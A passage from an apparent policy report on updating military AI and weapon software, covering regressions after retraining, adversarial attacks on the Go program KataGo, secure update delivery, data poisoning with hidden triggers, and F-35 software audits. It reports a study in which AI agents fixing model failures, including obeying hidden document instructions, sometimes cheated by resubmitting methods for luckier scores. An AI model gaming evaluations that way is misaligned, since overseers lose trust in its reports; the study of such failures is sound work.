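The simplest remedy is to keep the old examples and train on everything together. Somebody must have stored those examples and be willing to share them, and a contractor that regards its training data as a trade secret may refuse. Retraining on everything also prevents only the large losses. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, trained a model to sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 types. They then added 500 examples to the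 original 1,000 and trained a new model on all 1,500. Accuracy rose from 81.8 to 83.4 percent, a net gain of 64 right answers on 4,000 test requests. But 132 of the requests (3.3 percent) were negative flips, which the old model had sorted correctly and the new one got wrong.

A force will not always want its models to retain what they have learned. If the enemy starts using captured trucks, a model that still classifies them as friendly will be wrong. Engineers have to review old training examples as well as store them, or retraining will preserve outdated labels.

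### Reducing regressions

Several methods make an updated model behave more like the old one where the old one was right. The best-known is distillation, in which engineers train the new model both to give correct answers and to imitate the old one's outputs. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to pictures the old model had classified correctly. When they retrained a model of the same design, this cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent of cases and left accuracy almost unchanged.

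Ensembles did even better. An ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained models, so mistakes peculiar to one model tend to get outvoted. Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and the new model with ensembles, which reduced flips to 1.70 percent and also reduced errors overall. But the ensembles had about 16 times as many parameters as a single model, which may be too many for the computer on a small drone. Xie and colleagues found that ensembles helped less when the new model had a different design from the old one, cutting flips by about 21 percent on average, compared with 36 percent for distillation.

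Schumann and colleagues found a way to get much of the benefit without running extra models. They start the new training from the old model's parameters, and then mix the two sets:

mixed parameter = α × old parameter + (1 − α) × new parameter

An α of 1 gives the old model and an α of 0 gives the new one. Engineers look for a value in between that keeps the new model's accuracy while getting wrong as few as possible of the inputs the old model got right. For the voice assistant, this cut such flips from 3.3 to 1.4 percent, with accuracy still at 83.4 percent. Averaging 16 new models before the mixing cut flips to 0.7 percent. That takes 16 times as much training, but the weapon would still run only one model.

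Engineers can also adjust α in minutes, without retraining. If crews complained that an update had made familiar targets harder to recognize, the developers could move the model partway back toward the old version, though each new setting would need its own safety tests.

The method failed in one test of adding a new category to a model, which a force would often need to do, for example when an enemy introduced a new type of vehicle. When Schumann and colleagues added a fourth topic to a model that sorted news articles into three, mixing gave a flip rate of 3.6 percent, no better than the 3.5 percent from ordinary retraining. It did help on two other tasks with new categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that each new category pushes the existing ones closer together, so a small shift in a boundary can turn a confident right answer into a wrong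 one.

A force could instead keep both versions and send the riskiest cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 percent of cases. On one programming test, this repaired 5 of 17 flips (problems the old model solved but the new one got wrong) and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or three problems out of 164. On a math test, it repaired 12 of 45 flips, but accuracy fell slightly because the old model failed some problems that the new one had solved. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals for identifying risky cases after seeing the results, so a real user should expect to do worse.

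A safer version of this idea lets the system decline to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that leaves the original model unchanged and adds only a veto. Engineers set the veto's threshold by measuring how many right answers it would suppress. Like a rule against firing in a certain area, the veto can withhold a good answer but cannot create a new wrong one. This suits a weapon that can safely wait for a human decision, but not one with two seconds to stop a missile.

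*Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more experimental repair that restored lost math ability by copying selected layers from one version of a model into another. The test had only 50 questions, and at the longest answer length the gain from 36 to 40 percent amounted to two questions.

### Repairs that cover only the examples

An update can avoid regressions and still leave most of the original fault in place. A model retrained on pictures of tractors learns to recognize those tractors, and perhaps similar ones, but may still mistake a combine harvester for a tank. Waymo's cars still passed some stopped school buses after their update, though a remote worker's wrong answer caused at least one of those failures.

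The game of Go provides the most thorough test of such repairs. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat it with a simple trap. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. A novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

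KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions in which the trap was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested how well this worked in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The original attacker no longer won any games. But when the researchers trained it further against the repaired program, its win rate rose to 92 percent, although it won less often when KataGo searched longer before each move. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one and took only 8 percent as much computing as the defense.

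The contest went on for several rounds. The number of positions that KataGo examines before each move matters, because more search makes it harder to beat:

| KataGo version | Repair so far | Result of a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | Attacker won 97% (4,096 positions per move) |
| May 2023 | Practice against the ring trap | Attacker won 47% (4,096 positions) |
| December 2023 | More of the same practice | Ring attack won 65% (4,096 positions), and a different kind of attack won 91% (512 positions) |
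| May 2024 | Practice against both of those attacks | Larger ring attack won 56% (65,536 positions) |

Tseng and colleagues then tried a more systematic defense. For nine rounds, they trained an attacker to beat the program and retrained the program to beat the attacker. The final program could defeat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the latest attacker still won 42 percent of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained less than 5 percent as much as the defender, won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. Building the program on a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

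Go should have been an easy case because the rules never change, the program was already much better than its human opponents, and its developers knew exactly what the weakness was. Once people learn the idea behind the trap, they recognize it in any shape, but the program seems to have learned particular shapes. It failed again when the ring was larger or had a different group of stones inside it.

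The weakness may still be repairable despite these results. The attackers could play as many games as they needed against a copy of the program. This would be much harder for an enemy without a copy of a weapon's software, though an enemy might recover one from a crashed drone. Each repair seems to have narrowed the range of attacks that worked, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that much more training might make new attacks impractical to find. The tests end with the May 2024 version, so they do not show whether anyone has since fixed the weakness.

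An update can also make a model vulnerable to deception that the previous version resisted. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied seven image classifiers designed to resist pictures that an attacker has subtly altered. They found that a newer model could be harder to fool on average but still be fooled by altered versions of some pictures on which the older model had resisted every attack. An enemy's camouflage pattern that failed against one version of a weapon might therefore work against the next. Angioni and colleagues reduced the problem by training newer models to avoid it, but they tested their method on tiny pictures of everyday objects such as cats and trucks.

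### AI agents that repair models

The best recent evidence that retraining can remove a general fault comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents worked on ten known failures in open language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included stating known falsehoods under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours.

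The experiment had several safeguards against fixes that work only on the examples. Each failure had three to five tests that measured it differently. For harmful requests in disguise, one test added a string of odd characters, another used role-play, and a third reworded the request. The agents' score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so a method had to work on all of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and an additional test was hidden from them entirely.

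On that hidden test, the top-scoring method beat the untreated model for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations. When the agents worked with only one test, their fixes did not carry over to others, so the variety of the tests seems to explain much of the methods' success. Engineers who want to stop a weapon from mistaking tractors for tanks should probably collect examples of many kinds of farm and construction vehicles, in different weather and from different angles, and keep some kinds out of training to check the result.

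The agents were also fast. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because each person could submit an idea but not revise it, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. For a force at war, the speed matters more than whether the agents beat the humans, because if engineers can find a good repair overnight, writing the fix would take up only a small part of the exposure window.

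Chen and colleagues also had agents repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger commercial model. After it was trained on about 2,400 examples, its scores on the ten failures were close to those of the version Anthropic released. This makes it less likely that the approach works only on small models.

These repairs reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The agents had to preserve general ability, but the check rejected a method only if average scores on one of three tests clearly fell, so it could miss many negative flips. Somebody also had to understand each failure well enough to build several good tests for it before the agents could start. Passing fixed tests and simulated conversations is also easier than withstanding an opponent who trains against the repaired model, as the attackers did in Go. About 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 runs involved cheating, such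 as resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, so a force that automated its repairs would have to check the agents' work.

### From benchmarks to targets in war

These experiments used photographs of everyday objects, requests to voice assistants, exam questions and a board game, and none involved a weapon. Negative flips appeared with many kinds of data and several generations of models, so a target-recognition model will almost certainly have them too. But the rates in ordinary updates ranged from about 2 percent to 55 percent, depending on the model, the task and the method of counting, so a force cannot use them to predict the rate for its own weapon.

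Benchmarks also count every mistake equally, and their mix of cases is often chosen for convenience rather than to match the battlefield. Suppose half the pictures in a test show tanks and half show civilian vehicles. The old version recognizes 82 percent of the tanks and 98 percent of the civilian vehicles, and the new one recognizes 88 and 96 percent, so accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent. But on a road where only one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the results are different. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the new version finds 88 tanks instead of 82, but it also mistakes 396 civilian vehicles for tanks instead of 198. A force that looked only at the benchmark would field this update as an improvement.

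A negative flip can occur only where the two versions give different answers, so testers can find these flips by running both versions on recorded footage and having people check only the disagreements. If the model only has to decide whether each vehicle is a tank, people would have to check 800 of the 10,000 pictures in the earlier example. Testers can then count how many of the new errors would endanger civilians or friendly troops. This method will not reveal errors that both versions make.

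Better models will make negative flips rarer, because every negative flip is an error by the new version. If that version is wrong once in 1,000 cases, negative flips cannot exceed one in 1,000. AI is improving quickly, so this is a good reason to expect safer updates. But after an update, a force that uses such a model 2,000 times a day could still see up to two new errors a day, and an enemy who worked out what caused them could make them much more common.

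## Delivering and securing updates for weapons that are jammed or offline

A repaired model helps only once it is running on the weapon, and some weapons are hard to reach. Seawater and rock block most radio signals, so updating a submerged vehicle or a missile in a silo may require a cable or a technician's visit. The enemy also tries to jam the radio links to drones at the front. A force has to be sure that each update is its own, because an attacker who takes over the update system can send its own software to every weapon that the system serves.

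### Six months by mail

When Lionfish, an uncrewed undersea vehicle, needed new software, operators pulled the old software out and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. Doug Beck, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, described this at a conference covered by Taylor (2024) in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*. New tools cut the time to one or two weeks, and then to six days in an exercise with the Australians.

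Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by a software company that works on the Navy's undersea models, gives similar figures. It puts deployment at six days instead of six months, and retraining at six days instead of 12 months. These may be separate periods, so a correction could take 12 days. The Navy had tied changes in what a vehicle could recognize to its hardware maintenance, and the project separated the two. The Navy has since given Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, so it was presumably satisfied. Neither Beck nor Domino said how accurate the retrained models were.

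Before an update leaves the developer, an official has to accept its risks. This usually takes 12 months, though Lord and Patt describe a fast official who takes six weeks. If the developers work on an unclassified network, staff then move the file to the weapon's classified network, either through a gateway that inspects it or on a disk. A satellite, a ship or a courier carries it the rest of the way. The crew then takes the weapon out of service, installs the update, checks it and learns what has changed before returning the weapon to duty.

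Installing software on ships has become much faster. In 2023, engineers had to spend a week aboard a ship to install a planning program. In March 2024, the crew of USS Tripoli installed it themselves in four hours, and the Navy was aiming for 45 minutes, according to *NIWC Pacific empowers Sailors to perform first 'Sailor Capable Install'* (Piedfort, 2024). The ship was in San Diego but used the settings it would have at sea. If approval takes six weeks, though, the faster installation shortens the whole process only from 49 days to about 42.

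Crews also need time to learn the new version. DefenseScoop's *Over-the-air updates now ‘matter of course’ through Project Overmatch* (2024) reported that the Navy had been updating ships routinely, in port or by satellite, for about a year and a half. Elizabeth Nashold, a Navy official, said the Navy's standard training processes did not work as well at that pace. The Army had the same trouble with Patriot after 2003.

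Retraining can now be the quickest step. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes an exercise off Hawaii in which two helicopters dropped floating microphones to listen for an undersea threat. Operators on the ground labeled new sounds, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent a small update to the helicopters in flight over an encrypted link. The company's account doesn't mention a test for negative flips (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), and five minutes leaves little time for one. Skipping that test may be acceptable for a sonar aid whose suggestions a crew can question, but it would be reckless for a torpedo that chooses its own target.

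### How much fits through a weak link

A jammed or long-range radio link may carry only 100 kilobits per second, far less than an ordinary home connection. The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link:

1-gigabyte model: 8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

1-megabyte code change: 8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80 seconds

If jamming leaves the link working for only ten minutes in each hour, the retrained model takes about five and a half days to arrive, provided the weapon can resume an interrupted transfer. If the transfer has to restart after each interruption, the model never arrives. The code change still arrives in the first ten minutes that the link works. A rule against firing in a certain area is even smaller, which is another reason to send restrictions first and retrained models later.

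Sending a separate copy of the model to each of 1,000 weapons over one such link would take two and a half years. Broadcasting it to all of them at once would take 22 hours, plus time to resend any pieces that some weapons missed. A courier who takes a day to bring a memory card to a unit is about as fast as the link, and can carry dozens of models in the same time.

A partial update contains only what has changed. This works well for hand-written code, where a correction may affect a few lines. Ordinary retraining changes parameters throughout the model, so a list of the changes can be nearly as large as the model. Engineers can instead freeze most of the model and retrain a small part. If that part is 1 percent of the model, the update is 10 megabytes and takes about 13 minutes to send, but a part that small may not be able to learn the correction.

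Partial updates also work only on the version that engineers made them for. A weapon that has missed two releases needs both updates in the right order, or one made specially for it. Weapons that are often jammed or offline most need small files, but they are also the most likely to miss releases and so need several updates or a custom one.

### Weapons that nobody hears from

Jamming delays the detection of failures as well as the delivery of updates, because failure reports travel over the same link. A minute of video at 5 megabits per second takes 50 minutes to send over a 100-kilobit-per-second link, so developers may receive only a few still pictures of a suspicious strike, or nothing.

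Units may also stop transmitting deliberately. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) notes that the war in Ukraine has shown that even the smallest signals can draw an attack within minutes. A unit can receive a broadcast update without revealing its position, but it may not risk confirming that it has installed the update. Headquarters then cannot tell which weapons still have the fault.

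When jamming blocks failure reports, a weapon can look safer than it is. Suppose crews fire a fleet of weapons 2,000 times a day, 200 of them under jamming. A defect sends one shot in 2,000 at the wrong target when the link works, but one in 200 when it is jammed. The fleet would then average 0.9 wrongful engagements a day with a working link and 1.0 under jamming. Developers who rely on reports sent over the link would put the failure rate at one in 2,000 and miss more than half of the wrongful engagements.

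Onboard recorders help if the weapons come back, but many drones don't. At the least, a force should treat the status of a weapon that has not reported as unknown, rather than assume the weapon is working properly.

The exposure window also lasts until the fix reaches weapons that are out of contact. In the earlier example, an army with one wrongful engagement a day needed ten days to detect the defect and prepare a fix. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 weapons then receive the fix instantly, while the other 100 stay out of contact for 60 more days. The window lasts 70 days, and the expected total is 16 wrongful engagements, ten before the fix was ready and six afterward from the 100 weapons still without it.

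The army could program each weapon to restrict itself after, say, two weeks without contact. In this example, the rule would prevent most of the last six if the restriction covered the faulty function. But an enemy who learned of the rule could disable the weapons by jamming them for two weeks. The rule is therefore much better suited to a weapon that hunts for targets than to one that defends a base.

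### Several versions in one force

While an update spreads, some units have the new version and others the old one. This can be dangerous even if each version works well on its own. If one air defense battery's new software uses a new code for friendly aircraft, a neighboring battery with the old software may not recognize it.

If a ship's radar, sonar, launchers, displays and data links each have three versions in use, there are 243 possible combinations (3⁵), more than testers could try at sea. Ship Universe's *Warships Are Getting Over-the-Air Updates* warns that changing one part of a combat system can affect many others, and lists sending an update to the wrong ship configuration as a risk. The usual remedy is to approve a few complete sets of versions and block ships from running any other. A ship that has received four of the five updates in a new set must then keep running the old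 set until the last one arrives.

One advantage of having weapons on different software versions is that a fault in a new version can't affect all of them at once. A staged rollout uses this deliberately, but under jamming, the order in which units get the new version depends on the quality of their radio links.

### Signatures and divided keys

A digital signature lets a weapon check where an update came from without contacting anyone. The developer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret number, the private key, to turn it into a signature. The weapon holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone changes the file on the way, the signature no longer matches and the weapon rejects it. The check works the same way whether the update arrives by satellite link or on a memory card carried by courier.

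Signed updates are secure only if the private key stays secret, so security engineers divide the power to sign among several keys. Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five keys, and each key has a 5 percent chance of theft. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys is about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key. The thefts would not be independent if one administrator could access the computers holding all five keys. The army would also have to reach three keyholders before it could send an urgent fix.

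The Update Framework, an open design for protecting software updates, uses different keys for different tasks, such as approving files and confirming which release is the latest. Uptane, a standard for cars, builds on it. *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that earlier systems made carmakers choose between tailoring updates to each car and withstanding a break-in.

Uptane avoids that choice with two repositories. One holds all the genuine software, signed with keys the maker keeps offline. Renesas' *Securing automotive over air software updates* points out that a thief would need physical access to get these keys. The other repository uses online keys to tell each car which software to install. A thief with only the online keys could send cars bad instructions but could not make them accept software the maker had never signed.

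An offline weapon doesn't fit this design perfectly. *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* lists network connectivity as the standard's first precondition. A car also needs an accurate source of time to reject expired instructions. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a security fix by repeatedly presenting an old release as the latest. A weapon that has been in a bunker for three months can't easily verify that an instruction is current, and if it sets its clock by satellite, jamming may disrupt the signal. A courier can solve part of the problem by bringing newly signed instructions along with the software.

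Weapons should check their software when an update arrives and again at start-up. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature of the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. If a check fails, the weapon can load a stored backup. These checks catch corrupted and altered files, but they don't catch errors in a genuine update, such as one that misidentifies tractors as tanks.

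Signatures also do not show that an update has left the weapon's defenses intact. DOT&E reported that the Navy did not assess how a software update affected the Mk 48 torpedo's resistance to cyberattack, because the update was not designed to change it. Skipping the assessment may well have been a reasonable way to save time, but an update can have effects its designers did not intend, as CrowdStrike's file did when it stopped computers from starting.

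### Blocking old versions and keeping a way back

Old versions of the software also have genuine signatures. If version 8 closes a security hole in version 7, an attacker who can reinstall version 7 can reopen it. Engineers prevent this with a counter that only goes up. Once the counter reaches 8, the weapon will not install any version older than that.

The same counter blocks legitimate rollbacks. Suppose version 8 closes the hole but makes the weapon mistake ambulances for armored vehicles. The crew wants to return to version 7 immediately, but the weapon won't accept it. If the army leaves the counter at 7 for a month in case version 8 goes wrong, an attacker could reinstall version 7 and reopen the hole during that month.

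The developers could release version 9, which combines the old targeting model with the new security code. After some testing, that solves the problem for a connected weapon, but an offline weapon may wait weeks for the update. A better plan is to give the security code and the targeting model separate counters from the beginning. The crew could then restore the old model without removing the security fix. Testers would have to check the old model with the new code before every release, and the weapon would need enough memory for both models. The army would still have to permanently block an old model if the enemy had learned how to fool it.

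A commander could also ask for a signed permission that lets one named weapon go back one software version for a limited time. This gives an attacker very little to reuse, but the permission has to reach the weapon, so this method is least useful under jamming.

### SolarWinds and Viasat

In 2019 attackers whom the United States later identified as Russian intelligence officers got into SolarWinds, a company whose software manages computer networks. They inserted hidden code into its product before the company signed it, so the altered software had a valid signature when SolarWinds sent it out as a normal update in the spring of 2020. Checking the signature did not reveal the change, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The attackers then broke into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

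A staged rollout would probably not have helped either, because the hidden code stayed inactive at first and early customers had nothing to report. A better defense is for two separate teams to build the program from the same source code and compare the results before anyone signs the update. An attacker would then have to alter both builds in the same way, or hide the change in the source code, where reviewers might see it.

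Attackers disabled modems on the network of Viasat, a satellite internet company, without needing to alter an update. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, they used the network that managed customers' modems to send damaging commands. The modems executed the commands because they came through a trusted channel. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

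A fault that spread over the air within hours led Viasat to ship almost 30,000 replacement modems, a physical repair much like the retrofits of the missile era. Limiting how many devices one command could change in an hour would have contained the damage, but it would also slow urgent fixes. An army could let commands that restrict weapons reach the whole fleet at once, but require several people to approve any command that erases or replaces software. The restricting commands also need protection, because an enemy who could send them might switch off an air defense force just before an attack.

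Offline weapons are safer from attacks through malicious updates. The 100 weapons in the example that missed the fix would have missed a malicious update too. For a system whose failure would be catastrophic, such as a nuclear missile, updating by hand may well be worth the delay.

### Poisoned training data

An enemy that can influence a model's training data may not need to tamper with the update channel. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* lists this tactic, known as data poisoning, among military planners' concerns. A force that retrains its models on footage from the front is training them partly on scenes the enemy arranged. Someone with access to the stored data could also change its labels. The developers would then sign the resulting model without knowing that its training data had been manipulated.

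Ordinary tests may miss the damage because a poisoned model can behave normally except when its input contains a particular marking or sound. If testers run the old and new versions on recorded footage without the marking, the outputs will match. The force can reduce the risk by recording where each example came from, having a second person check new labels, and limiting how much training data comes from any one source, but these steps take longer than five minutes.

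GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey on a plan to gather the Army's data in one protected place and run AI on it there. One store is easier to guard than many, but an intruder could corrupt much more data at once.

### The Army's NGC2 network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's new battlefield network, which combines software from many companies and gives commanders a shared picture of the battle. It can help direct weapons, though it is not a weapon itself. In one test of the network, soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions. Anduril, the defense company leading the work, had a prototype running eight weeks after winning the contract.

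On September 5, 2025, an internal Army memo called the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system "very high risk". Any authorized user could open any application and all of its data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Anduril said the memo was out of date and that it had already addressed the concerns. The Army's chief information officer called the memo part of a process for finding and reducing such problems. That is a fair defense of a prototype, since the Army should want to find problems at that stage, but it would not excuse the same flaws in a network already used in war.

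By the summer of 2026 the Army had tightened its practice. The platform now has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The Army puts each application through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before admitting it, and security teams keep scanning it afterward. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reported that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into it. Quarantine could have stopped a SolarWinds-style intruder from spreading. But a false alarm in combat could remove an application that soldiers were relying on to locate friendly troops.

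The Army will have mixed versions of NGC2 for years. Two divisions tested different software prototypes. III Armored Corps is receiving two of the system's four layers, while I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is due to get all four. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but no detailed schedule of when each unit will be equipped.

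There is less evidence on performance over weak connections. GAO cites an early 2026 Army evaluation that found the communications equipment worked well but had not been fully stressed. The evaluators left simulated jamming and poor connections to later events. At a large exercise in the Mojave Desert that July, connectivity problems cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Some of the hardware also overheated.

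In *Army leaders* (2026), an announcement made after the exercise, the U.S. Army quotes the division's commander calling NGC2 "functional but not optimized" and promises continuous delivery from then on, but does not say how long an update takes to reach every unit. In October the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand the system, beginning with I Corps. Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reports that Anduril considers the Pacific a much harder problem, because units there may be thousands of miles apart with disrupted communications. Before relying on quick patches there, the Army should measure how long a patch takes to reach the last unit when the links are jammed.

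## Audits and rules for updating military software

The F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon, is a good test of whether software updates can make up for concurrency. Factories built more than 1,000 of the aircraft before pilots finished initial operational testing, and the program planned to correct and improve them through regular software releases. The results are unusually well documented. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran, has reviewed the program every year since 2005, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reports on it separately.

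### New aircraft that could do less than old ones

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the F-35 new main computers, memory and cockpit displays. Block 4, a package of planned improvements, depends on it. TR-3 costs $1.9 billion and was about three years late in 2025, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). Defense One (2025) reported that GAO blamed unstable software, along with quality problems and late deliveries of the new processor. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for a year, until July 2024, and finished aircraft went into storage.

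To restart deliveries, the program wrote a "truncated" version of the software that switched off some combat functions older F-35s already had. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that 158 aircraft had been delivered with TR-3 by the end of September 2025, and that the US services had received none that were ready for combat. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, responded to GAO's criticism by saying it had completed all the design, building and testing that the TR-3 contract required. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can fulfill a contract without delivering combat-ready aircraft.

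A later software release could fix this failure and make the new aircraft ready for combat without a rebuild, as proponents of early fielding would expect. But if a war had started in 2025, the services would have had to fight without them. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time an F-35 could perform all its missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 drop partly to new jets waiting for software, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion, so the software's share of the decline is unknown.

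Software updates haven't removed the need for retrofits on the F-35 either. Most of the 812 aircraft that the US services had received by September 2025 carried the previous computers, TR-2. Technicians would have to replace these one aircraft at a time to add the Block 4 functions that need TR-3. Funding and contract delays have held up such work even on the program's test aircraft. A typical trial needs eight fully equipped jets, so the program has to modify about 12 to allow for breakdowns. Block 4 will cost over $6 billion more than first estimated and finish at least five years later, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Military AI could easily have the same problem, because a better model may need a faster chip than the one already in the weapon.

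### Thirteen versions of one release

Software for the older TR-2 aircraft also ran into trouble. DOT&E compares the three latest releases:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First test flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not yet released in September 2025 |
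| All planned functions included | Yes | No | No |

In February 2024 the operational testers halted their tests of 30R08 because it was unstable and had critical faults. They resumed some tests that October. In fiscal year 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the 17 were about functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E takes as a sign that the developers had not tested adequately for regressions. Combat units received no new capability that year.

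Repeated fixing does not guarantee steady progress if the fixes keep breaking other things. The F-35's developers produced at least 13 versions of 30R08 in 45 months, or about one every three and a half months, and still could not finish it. This record is relevant even though Lord and Patt, who criticize the F-35's large, infrequent releases, could fairly object that its troubles do not count against small, frequent updates.

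The developers also lacked good information about in-flight failures. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems while flying, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system cannot record these resets automatically, and pilots have often not reported them. An uncrewed weapon has no pilot to ask, so it would need automatic records from its first day in service.

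### A simulator that arrived late

The F-35's operational testing had to wait for its combat simulator. Schmidt and Guertin write that the people who first tried to build it underestimated how hard it would be to make the simulation match real-world data. The program abandoned that design and started again. Pilots flew the 64 required trials in September 2023, and DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began.

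The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024. If concurrency were measured from that date, the aircraft would score zero on the Congressional Budget Office's formula, because its initial operational testing was over. But factories had already built the first 1,000 aircraft under earlier, partial approvals. A program can therefore look cautious if officials count only the last approval.

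The simulator needs updates too. The version for aircraft running 30R08 software was due for formal approval in fiscal year 2027, about five years after that software first flew. DOT&E called the program's contracts for later simulator versions unacceptable because they covered too few releases. An army that updated a drone every month but its simulator every few years would be testing software that units no longer used, and the simulated enemy would also be out of date.

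### What auditors can count

Auditors are good at measuring delay. They can use a program's own records to compare planned dates with actual ones, or to count how many versions a release took. GAO found, for example, that Lockheed Martin delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. Auditors can also check whether a program followed its process, such as whether testers completed the trials in an approved plan. DOT&E reported that the F-35 test team had carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests in fiscal year 2025.

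The harm that a delay prevents is much harder to measure than the delay itself. When testers halted their work on 30R08, they may have saved pilots from a dangerous fault or held up software that would have helped more than it hurt. No unit took the software into combat, so there are no combat results to judge by. Every later audit includes the delay and leaves out any accident that testing prevented. Audits are also unlikely to count a pilot who dies because a useful function arrived two years late.

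A staged rollout could supply some of the missing evidence. If half of the squadrons, chosen at random, received a release six months before the others, analysts could compare how often pilots in each half had to reset their systems or abandon a mission. The comparison would measure frequent faults, provided the aircraft recorded them, but would probably miss a rare, fatal fault because six months of flying might not trigger it.

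In July 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of GAO's latest F-35 report by marking it as Controlled Unclassified Information, a label for material that is sensitive but not secret. South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026) reports that Congress's four defense committees still received it. Lawmakers can therefore keep pressing the program, but independent engineers can't check the findings, and allies that fly the aircraft may not see them. Britain's defense ministry said in September that it had not seen the report.

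### Which rules cover which systems

The F-35's problems mostly involve hand-written software. For AI, the Pentagon has several sets of rules, and they cover different systems:

| Rule | Systems covered | Effect on updates |
|---|---|---|
| Software Acquisition Pathway (2020) | Programs that mainly deliver custom software | Frequent releases, with testing and security checks built into development |
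| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | New tests after changes that affect how the weapon operates |
| AI strategy memorandum (January 2026) | AI across the department, with a 30-day aim for vendors' models | New models available within 30 days of public release |

Suppose a company releases a new version of a language model. If soldiers use the model to draft emails, the 30-day aim applies, and a bad version will waste some of their time. If a headquarters uses it to suggest targets, the 30-day aim seems to apply too, because the memorandum makes no exception for such uses. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't apply, since software that advises a staff is not itself a weapon. If the model helps an armed drone select and attack targets, the directive applies, and the developers have to test the drone again. The headquarters tool may therefore have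 the weakest safeguards relative to the harm it could do.

Under the directive, a change in how a weapon operates requires new testing, even when machine learning caused the change. The tests have to show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The rule is sensible, but its value depends on how thoroughly developers test. The F-35's developers tested for regressions, but operational testers still found many.

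The rule is also department policy rather than law. In the January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and ordered the department's AI office to align existing AI guidance with the new strategy. He did not mention Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the re-testing or whether the directive will change.

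### Retraining without instructions

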